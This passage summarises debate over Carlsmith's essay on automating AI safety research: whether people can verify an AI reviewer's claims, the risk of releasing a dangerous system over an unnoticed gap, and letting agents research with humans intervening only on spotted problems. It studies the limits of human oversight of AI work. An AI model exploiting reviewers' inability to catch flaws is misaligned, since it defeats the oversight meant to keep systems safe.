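One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that verification can support this plan, because nobody can confirm an AI reviewer's claim that a theory is missing no important idea. Carlsmith replies that developers have the same difficulty when they ask an AI for a better model design, and that he is looking for reasons safety research would be harder to automate than other research. A plausible reason is that a company that overlooks a gap in a safety argument may release a dangerous system, whereas overlooking a better design leaves it with a less efficient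 model.

Carlsmith also suggests that agents could continue their research without approval for every step, while people review it and intervene only when they find a problem. This would save a lot of time, but it relies on reviewers noticing the problems, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt they can do.

Another commenter argues that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate, because developers can eventually tell from revenue or chip production whether it worked, and can usually recover from a failure. Carlsmith largely agrees. He thinks limiting how fast capabilities advance is very important even if automated safety research succeeds, and that laws or shared norms will probably have to restrain the least cautious developers.
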